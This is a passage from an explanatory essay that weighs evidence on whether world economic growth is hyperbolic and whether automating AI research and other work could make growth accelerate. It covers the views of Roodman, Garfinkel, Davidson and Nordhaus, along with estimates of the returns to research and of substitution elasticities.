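All three readings allow for fast growth after 1800, so telling them apart requires evidence from the periods before and after the Industrial Revolution. World output rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BC and 1500. Roodman's estimated exponent implies that the growth rate should have risen about sixteenfold over that time. The other two readings don't require any rise after about 5000 BC.

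### Where the early figures come from

What We Owe the Future found only two serious attempts to reconstruct world output over the long run, one by DeLong and one by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Both combine estimates of population with estimates of income per head.

Most of the population figures before 1500 come originally from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman attributes this largely to authors copying and adjusting one another's numbers. A population database built for climate modelling gives margins of error of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

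Figures for the hunting era are less reliable. Hanson's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 paper that assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre on 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land. Roodman points out that this makes 9.7 million people, more than twice the number alive when farming began. Hanson's figure of 10,000 for two million BC comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which people today descend, and the total population may have been much larger. His growth rate for the first era therefore has almost no support.

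Estimates of early income involve even more guesswork. DeLong noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and he applied this relation to population growth back to one million BC. Roodman objects that DeLong measured the relation while incomes were rising above subsistence, then applied it to a period before that rise began. The method gives a rise in income from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453.

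DeLong also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to allow for new and better goods. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which includes this adjustment. Without it, Hanson's reported 37-fold rise in world product over the twentieth century would be nearer 19-fold. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount that nobody can measure.

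Roodman's series uses Maddison's incomes from AD 1 onwards and assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. Where he had population figures but no incomes, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

Between 10,000 BC and 1500, income per head in this series rises from $400 to $566, or half a doubling, while population doubles almost seven times. The early output figures therefore mostly reflect the population guesses, so their resemblance to Kremer's population curve is not independent evidence for that curve.

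Roodman tested how much errors in the data might matter. He lowered all the output figures, cutting the oldest by almost two-thirds and the newest by 1%, and then raised them in the same proportions. The median predicted year of infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts every early figure in the same direction, and separate errors at different dates could change the shape of the curve much more.

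### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, who researches the long-term effects of AI, made the most detailed challenge to the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found very little evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

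He first took the standard population figures at face value and fitted the equation

growth rate of population = aP^b

where P is population, a is a constant and b equals r−1 in the growth equation used earlier. If b is zero, growth is exponential. Kremer's simple model requires b to be 1, but any value above zero eventually produces a singularity.

Garfinkel started in 10,000 BC and added later dates one at a time. The estimate of b did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the estimate was significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, there was again no evidence of acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

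Fitting the equation to the whole record does not settle whether growth kept accelerating or jumped once, because a single jump also produces a positive b. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that does not grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year. The fitted b would be well above zero, although growth never accelerated within either period. Kremer's close fit over a million years is therefore compatible with a single take-off.

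Garfinkel also looked for better data. Archaeologists can estimate how a region's population changed by radiocarbon-dating bones, charcoal and other remains and counting how many come from each period. They then adjust the counts because older remains are more likely to have disappeared. Most of the published graphs he examined show a burst of growth, often when intensive farming began, followed by a flat or falling population. Growth in the few thousand years around each burst was about as fast as the usual estimates of growth from AD 1 to 1500, which is hard to reconcile with steady acceleration.

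Garfinkel read these patterns from other people's graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. In the discussion of his post, he gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were almost useless for choosing between the two theories. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he doubted these data could track population when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind.

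Some radiocarbon evidence also counts against separate growth eras. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time. If this holds more widely, farming did not cause the 250-fold jump in Hanson's account.

### Why industry might have been a one-off

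Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which growth sped up over a few centuries because a barrier fell or a new feedback loop began. In the economic historian Robert Allen's version, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and England also had cheap coal, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel were profitable there but not elsewhere. Once firms were inventing such machines, growth could sustain itself and spread to other countries.

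Much of Garfinkel's case concerns where industry began. If more people mean more inventions, it is odd that industry began in Britain when China had about 30 times as many people and comparable technology. He also argues that different things drove growth before and after industrialization. Chinese growth between AD 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, newly cleared land and wider markets, and less from machines. Almost all energy came from plants, as food, animal feed or fuel, which limited how much each person could produce.

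The spread of potatoes and maize also complicates the record. Both reached Europe and Asia from the Americas after 1500 and let farmers use land that suited neither wheat nor rice. The population surge that followed looks like acceleration on a graph, but this exchange of crops between continents could happen only once.

### The replies

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b was 1, but a singularity only requires b to be above zero. Garfinkel agreed, and his estimate of b from data up to 1700 ranged from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but its upper end is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from output. Garfinkel's result is therefore much stronger evidence against Kremer's curve than against Roodman's.

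Roodman also criticised the way most of this literature measures fit. Any curve can match any history if the leftover errors are allowed to take any form. A proper test needs a model of the random shocks, including how a plague or a good century affects what comes after it. Garfinkel, who had used a simpler error term, replied that the data were so poor that he would give little weight to any result that depended on how the errors were modelled.

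Roodman conceded that it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes might be in the past. But he pointed out that separate eras do not rule out a singularity. If the economy grows over a hundred times faster in each new era than in the last, and each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, then each era is far shorter than the one before, and an endless series of them would fit into a finite time.

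Christiano defended continuous acceleration with a calculation. If the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have been slower earlier.

But he accepted that this depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. The *Atlas* puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, growth averaged 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% a year afterwards. If the true population in AD 1 was 36% higher, the two rates were equal and growth did not accelerate. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin.

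Christiano still preferred the hyperbola because it is simpler than a series of eras and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. China's failure to industrialise first did not trouble him, since differences of a few centuries are noise in a model covering 10,000 years. This defence is fair, but it means that the history of any one country can hardly count against the model.

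The formal comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Hanson found that his model of growth eras fitted the data far better than the best hyperbola, but his formula has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Roodman's statistical test strongly rejected exponential growth at one constant rate since prehistory, but Hanson and Garfinkel reject that too. Neither comparison tested a model with a single take-off.

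### The slowdown since the 1960s

Recent data are far more reliable, and they count against the hyperbola. *Hyperbolic growth* quotes an argument that world output grew by around 6% a year in 1965 and has since doubled three times, but now grows by only about 3.5% a year. With Roodman's exponent, three doublings should have raised the growth rate to about 19%. According to the same argument, such a slowdown over three doublings is apparently unprecedented, and peak growth may be behind us. The claim about precedent is weak, since early figures are too sparse to show whether earlier doublings brought similar slowdowns.

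Roodman's equation treats the shocks in successive periods as independent. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Christiano pointed out that one slow doubling probably makes another more likely. Allowing for this would make the slowdown less surprising but also make the model's dates less precise.

The fall in births explains more of the lack of acceleration. As Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, models in which ideas become harder to find predict acceleration only while higher output leads to more people. This is consistent with the record of the leading economies, where growth has not accelerated since about 1880.

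Falling birth rates explain why growth stopped accelerating better than they explain why it then fell. World population growth has dropped by about one percentage point since its peak in 1968, while output growth has dropped by about two and a half. Most of the decline therefore comes from slower growth in income per head, partly because Japan and western Europe finished their postwar catch-up. The theory also has difficulty with the United States, where population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s but income per head kept growing at about the same rate. To explain this, the theory has to rely on ideas from abroad or a rising share of people in research.

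The slowdown therefore refutes a single hyperbolic equation for all periods, but not the feedback between people and ideas behind it. It also gives that feedback little support, because Kremer added falling births to his model after they had begun to fall. The other readings gain little support too. Hanson's preferred fit also predicted faster growth, and a single take-off is compatible with the slowdown partly because it predicts so little.

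### Straight lines with breaks

Recent work questions whether growth is exponential even in normal times. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, across many countries and periods, tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the weak-link models.) Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first but by only 1% after 50 years. The additive model matched professional forecasts better than the exponential one, and their statistical comparison favoured it even when they started by assuming it was unlikely.

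Over longer periods, Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These three breaks do not fit neatly with a single take-off, and the fall in percentage growth between them does not fit Hanson's eras of steady growth. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, Philippon suggests that breaks occur at random, with a chance of about 0.5% to 1% each year. The blog describes this as unsatisfying because a fixed chance of a break does not explain why growth has sped up so much over the long run.

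These results concern productivity, so they do not directly test whether total output, which also depends on the number of people and machines, has followed a hyperbola. But they show that the last four centuries, which have the best data, can be interpreted in yet another way.

### What the record can support

The record supports one firm conclusion, that growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution and stayed high, which is enough to reject the idea that growth rates cannot change much. Garfinkel, who doubts that long-run growth has been hyperbolic, still thought that two past jumps would justify better-than-even odds of at least one more at some point. But the first of those jumps, at the start of farming, is itself uncertain, and we can't tell from such odds whether the next would come in 20 years or in 2,000. The case for a jump this century has to rest on what AI can do to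 research and production.

Better population figures for 5000 BC to 1500, especially for AD 1 and for isolated regions, would help most in choosing among the three readings. A growth rate that rose throughout that period would favour the hyperbola. A lasting jump in the rate when each region took up farming, followed by steady growth, would favour separate eras, while no lasting jump would favour a single take-off. Researchers would also need to fit all three models to the data up to a given century, score their forecasts for the next one, and repeat this for each century.

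According to Davidson, Roodman's model implied a 50% chance that world growth would reach 30% a year by 2043. If growth is still near 3% then, the hyperbolic model will have failed again, but it will be as hard as it is now to tell whether past growth came in separate eras or a single take-off.

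## Do research gains outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas?

Researchers can measure how productive research is today, though the historical record cannot show whether another jump in growth lies ahead. The returns to research are the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles. In the automation models, this is the ratio λ/β. Many writers on AI call it r, but it differs from the exponent r in the growth equation.

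When AI does all the research, progress accelerates if returns are above one, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the level of technology, and fades if they are below one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much new effort as the last, so the technology must at least double each time to supply enough AI researchers to keep progress from slowing.

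Effort counts cumulatively because inventions build on all earlier work, so 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100. When effort and technology have both grown at steady rates, the returns are the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

### More researchers for the same progress

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the rising difficulty of research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending. They found that this ratio had fallen sharply over several decades for computer chips, crops, medical research and the American economy as a whole.

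Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the growth that each researcher produced halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

Ideas can become harder to find even when the returns to research are well above one. Bloom and his co-authors' figures roughly match the returns used in the automation models, about 5 for chips and one-third for the whole economy. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over four decades, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. In the whole economy, income per person growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and research effort has to double 2.7 times in that period. Growth in a fully automated loop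 would accelerate with the chip industry's returns but fade with those of the whole economy.

### Estimates for software and chips

Most estimates for software lie between these two cases, and many are close to 1. The table draws on figures that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill collected and on Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Technology | Central estimate | Range |
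|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | – |
| AI software, after adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The last row is an estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They started from the efficiency of image-recognition software, raised the figure because AI also becomes able to do new things, and lowered it for limits such as scarce computing power for experiments. Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed similar evidence in 2025. They compared how fast software efficiency doubled with how fast research inputs grew, and obtained returns of 1 to 4. They considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for limited computing power.

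Because the central estimates are so close to one, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%. For chip technology they put the chance at about 65%. They started from returns of 5 and cut this to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. They then doubled the figure to 6, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI. They lowered it to 4 because the easy improvements are made first, and cut it further because some experts think chips are approaching physical limits.

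Of the three loops, the one in which robots build chip factories received the highest odds, about 80%. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which already gives returns of one. Better robots raise that figure, and scarcer raw materials lower it. The returns of separate loops add up, so the odds rise to about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three.

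These odds are judgements in what Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call a rough research note. If they fully trusted the estimate that returns are comfortably above one, it would justify odds much higher than 65%. They also assume that neither regulation nor culture slows anything down, so the actual chances are lower.

If the returns did stay above one, progress could speed up quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that the pace of progress would then rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if there were no other bottlenecks. They used estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research.

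That result depends on an average λ of 1.40, although most growth models put λ at one or less. With the same returns, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years if λ were 1 and about three years if it were 0.6. The acceleration still occurs at these lower values, but all of these figures depend on the returns staying near 1.4.

The returns to research are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers in a field by counting the people who had published in it, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements made to a model after its main stage of training, so the true returns could be higher than estimated.

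### Experiments, data and judgement

A more serious problem is that these estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, the returns would be lower in a loop with a fixed supply of chips.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed 2,700-fold, while those that help at any size contributed only 2.6-fold over the 11 years. Research staff at leading AI companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, so if only the gains that don't depend on scale counted, the returns to research would be about 0.1.

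That is probably too pessimistic. Developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more computing power, and if the supply had been fixed, they might have found other improvements. But it shows that the estimates depend heavily on what happens when computing power stops growing.

Experiments need computing power too. In 2024, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If the number of AI researchers multiplied but the supply of chips stayed the same, many researchers would have to wait for results.

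Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58 if all research computing counts and about zero if only experiments at the scale of the largest models count. At 2.58, more researchers could largely replace missing chips, but at zero they would be useless without more chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on whether small experiments can reliably predict what works in large models, and that nobody has enough data to tell.

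Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. This is partly true of research on algorithms, where an AI system can quickly test whether a change helps. Biology often requires slow, expensive real-world experiments, so a feedback loop that works for software may not work there.

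Human judgement is the remaining bottleneck. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that Benjamin Jones, who wrote an early paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, applied the weak-link argument to research in 2025. One weak link may be choosing which questions are worth asking. The paper also cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%.

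Tadepalli's model treats research much as Erdil and Besiroglu treated production in their example of 90% automation. If AI did 80% of research tasks at no cost and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, research effort could rise 25-fold. This would be a one-time increase unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

### A threshold of 15% per point

These bottlenecks make it hard to predict the returns after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead tested whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

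returns to research × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from more efficient algorithms > 1

One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The analysis puts the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For progress to sustain itself, doubling efficiency must then also double research effort, so each additional point must raise research effort by about 15%.

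Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models to see how close AI companies are to this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

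Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only human work, which is one part of research effort. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain from the newest models may be larger.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite estimates of 2.5 and ten times. At ten times, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. At 2.5 times, the threshold would be 18%. The conclusion of "not yet" therefore fits their preferred figures, but a better measurement of algorithmic progress could change it.

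Their calculation also leaves out the economic loop, and including it would make acceleration easier to reach. But even a self-sustaining acceleration might affect only narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms and solving problems with checkable answers. AI research could then speed up greatly while the rest of the economy kept growing at about its old rate.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

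Tadepalli's model holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed. In the model, AI has to improve fast enough in both capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, which is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

If AI improves only in efficiency, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only its capability improves, AI can do a larger share of the work, but the same computing power and the same amount of AI labour have to cover more tasks.

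Tadepalli estimated separate returns for each. For efficiency, he divided its yearly growth rate of 0.92 by research staff growth of 0.86 (both continuous rates), which gives returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli measured capability by each model's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. These estimates give returns of 3.45.

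Estimates of these returns are highly uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from the ranges that published studies support. Most efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and most capability returns fell between 0.60 and 8.22. Both returns were above one in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability.

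He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can show only whether AI labour could sustain the loop if that computing power were never scarce. It also assumes that some tasks always need people, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

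### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures that seem to show the loop already operating. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

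All of these figures are self-reported. To calculate the 26%, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

The share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster research advances, because writing code may not have been the bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, with his value of 0.61 for σ, even unlimited AI labour on 26% of the work would only about double research effort. That is well short of the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, though AI also helps with work it doesn't complete by itself.

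The same figure gives a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for capability returns. If the human share of the work fell from 99% to 74% in five months, his formula gives about 1. That is probably too low, because companies may be slow to hand over work that AI could already do. Still, it suggests that growth in time horizons on METR's tasks may overstate how fast AI takes over real research.

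OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI very useful, but it also means research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Unless algorithms have also improved faster, the returns to research are lower than they estimated.

Evidence from outside the companies is weaker and points to smaller gains. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but these figures are also self-reported. In an earlier METR trial, with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI.

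Companies could settle much of this by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on AI researchers. They also propose randomised trials to measure how much more research a team completes when it switches to a more capable model, the number that matters most for their test.

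## Can machines replace enough human work, and do the data show it yet?

Faster AI research would raise growth in the wider economy only if machines could also take over enough of the work done there. In growth models, this depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Nordhaus argues that if σ is above one, growth will rise, perhaps extremely fast, but if it is below one, even rapid progress in information technology will eventually make no difference.

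Published values of σ lie on both sides of one. Part of the reason is that they measure different things.

### What the estimates measure

Most estimates concern capital and labour. Economists cannot observe this σ directly, so they infer it from how the division of income changes as capital becomes more plentiful:

capital share / labour share = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital earns one-third of income and capital per worker doubles. Capital's share then rises to about 36% if σ is 1.25, stays at 33% if σ is 1, and falls to 27% if σ is 0.7.

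The studies that Nordhaus reviews disagree on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues found values mostly below one in 1961, while Ernst Berndt's 1976 estimates clustered around 1.2. In a 2008 survey, Robert Chirinko favoured values below one. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25 for recent decades, when labour's share of income fell in much of the world. The same year, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used data on individual factories to estimate a value of 0.7 for American manufacturing.

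Nordhaus also made his own estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, using American business data for 1948 to 2014. He got 1.08 when he assumed that technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. Capital's share of income can rise because machines easily replace workers or because new technology happens to favour capital, and income figures alone cannot separate the two. He concludes that "the data speak softly if at all".

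The table sets his estimates beside the values that weak-link models use.

| What replaces what | σ | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for labour, 1948–2014 | 0.66 to 1.12 | change in income shares as capital per worker rose |
| Information-processing equipment for other capital, 1929–2015 | 1.57 | change in the make-up of the capital stock as prices fell |
| The same, 2000–2015 | 0.71 | the same |
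| One consumer good for another, 1929–1990 | 0.1 to 0.9 | change in spending as relative prices changed |
| One task for another | 0.3 or 0.5 | chosen by the modellers |

Nordhaus describes the figures for information equipment as showing substitution between information capital and other inputs. But his calculation compares information capital with all capital, so it shows firms buying computers in place of other equipment, not computers replacing workers.

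The estimates for consumer goods are even less relevant to whether machines can replace human work. People who can buy cheap phones still want haircuts, so σ between these two goods is low. But this σ doesn't measure whether a machine could cut hair, and if machines could make phones and cut hair equally well, a low σ between the two would not hold back growth.

The value of σ is lower between tasks than between capital and labour because firms reassign work. When machines become cheaper, firms give them tasks that people used to do, so capital looks like a fairly good substitute for labour across the whole economy, even if each task remains essential. A σ of 0.3 between tasks is therefore compatible with a σ near 1 between capital and labour. Estimates for capital and labour put only an upper limit on σ between tasks, so they can't establish the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

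### Machines unlike those in the data

All of these estimates come from machines that did some tasks and left the rest to people. Nordhaus uses aircraft to show why the effect of partial automation is a poor guide to the effect of full automation. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

The estimates also come from firms organised around human workers. A bakery with ovens at human height and eight-hour shifts can replace few of its bakers when wages rise. A bakery designed to run without bakers would need none, but the data don't include such bakeries if they were collected before anyone could build one.

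Coey makes several related objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. It has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, because that is where an improvement pays most. It also treats the research process as fixed, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. And it has no digital workers. If it did, the output of each task would be

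task output = work by ordinary machines + work by people + work by digital workers

Unlike people, digital workers would be an accumulable input.

These are good reasons to doubt that past parameters will hold, but they don't show how far the parameters will move. Slow tasks have offered high rewards for improvement before. In an earlier study of American industries, Nordhaus found that those with slow productivity growth tended to take a rising share of spending, though the link was only marginally significant. Firms therefore had a growing incentive to improve these industries, yet the industries remained slow. Digital workers would also relieve a bottleneck only if they could do the slow task, such as rewiring a house. Coey accepts that such extensions are far easier to propose than to model.

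Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output. The essay predicts that robots will be able to do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. On its reading, Jones's slow scenario puts such robots in the 2040s or later. The essay adds that the data behind that scenario end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

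The logic is right for inputs that firms can accumulate. If machines can do every task, a firm that runs short of one kind of work can buy more machines for it, so no shortage of labour lasts. But σ between machines and anything that remains scarce, such as energy, would still matter. The date is much less certain, because it assumes that rapid progress in cognitive tests will extend to physical work, and the essay's main evidence for this is a few demonstrations of robot dexterity.

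The weak-link reply is that machines would have to master a long and changing list of tasks. Nordhaus writes that, to bring about a singularity, computers would have to lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children and select presidential candidates. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new, more complex ones that people do better, so people may have moved on to other work by the time machines master today's tasks. Nordhaus replies that sufficiently capable machines could take over the work of automation and automate tasks faster than new ones appear.

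### How fast automation would have to be

Explosive (super-exponential) growth can survive these bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues found, if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for past growth gives an idea of how fast that is. As people move to the tasks that remain, output per worker grows each year by about

m / (1−σ)

where m is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Their historical figure for m is about 1.7%.

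If σ is 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year, ten times the historical pace. The figure is about 12% if σ is 0.5. These calculations compound the gains because the simple ratio is inaccurate for changes this large. The pace of automation therefore matters more than the exact value of σ within the range that weak-link models use. Growth would keep speeding up only if the pace of automation also kept rising.

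AI took over about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in five months of 2026, by the company's own ratings. This is much faster than the required pace, but Anthropic builds AI and does most of its work on computers, and nothing comparable has happened in nursing or construction.

### Nordhaus's two routes to a singularity

Nordhaus asked what the whole economy would look like if such a takeover had begun. He circulated a first draft in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published the paper in 2021. He considers two routes to a takeover, one through what people buy and the other through how firms produce.

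The route through spending is the opposite of Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol argued that industries with slow productivity growth, such as live music, become relatively expensive, take a growing share of spending and drag down average growth. Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Spending moves towards handicrafts if σ between the two is below one, as in Baumol's argument, but if σ is above one, it moves towards information and average growth rises.

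This route is slow. In his example, σ is 1.25 and the price of computers falls by 10% a year relative to other goods. Computers' share of spending then rises from 2% to 2.6% in a decade, close to what happened after 2000. At that pace, computers would take more than 150 years to reach half of all spending. Even then, the economy could never grow faster than its fastest-growing industry.

The route through production has no such ceiling. Here the economy combines labour with information capital, which becomes more efficient every year, and its growth rate is

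growth = α × (growth in efficiency + growth in capital) + (1−α) × growth in labour

where α is capital's share of income. If σ is below one, α falls towards zero, and growth eventually depends on labour alone. If σ is above one, α rises towards one. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, so the same saving rate buys more capital every year, and growth speeds up.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the workforce is constant, the efficiency of capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth is super-exponential but has no finite-time singularity, and after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also accelerate, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

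In 1965, Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and leading economist, expected computers to do anything a person could do, but thought productivity would keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thinks Simon went wrong by assuming capital's share of income would stay nearly constant.

### Six tests on American data

The production model predicts several changes that should be visible in official statistics. Nordhaus checked for them in data up to about 2015 and counted growth of 20% a year as a singularity.

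| Test | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is σ between capital and labour above one? | close to one | ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | up by about half a point a year since 2000 | positive, with 20% growth around 2100 |
| Is capital growing ever faster than output? | the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | negative |
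| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | yes, mostly through intellectual property such as software | positive, with 20% growth more than 100 years away |
| Is productivity accelerating outside information technology? | not across industries in general | negative |

In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of income. He extended the trend in capital's share until it reached that level, which gave a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock. Since no test pointed to an earlier date, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

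The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If statisticians underestimate how much the technology improves, the unmeasured improvement appears as higher productivity in the industries that use it, such as airlines. Nordhaus found no general acceleration in those industries. Productivity in computers and electronics grew by 8% a year between 1987 and 2014, but no other industry came close.

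Consumer spending on information technology is about 2.5% of national output. If official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus regards as an upper bound, they would understate overall growth by 0.25 points. (The 2017 version of his paper mistakenly gives 0.025.) An error of that size would matter when productivity growth is 1%, but it is too small to hide a singularity.

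Kurzweil blames much of the missing growth on free services, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. He values the time that American adults spent on Facebook in 2020 at $287 billion. This is between 1% and 2% of American output, and it built up over more than a decade, so counting it would have added little more than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth.

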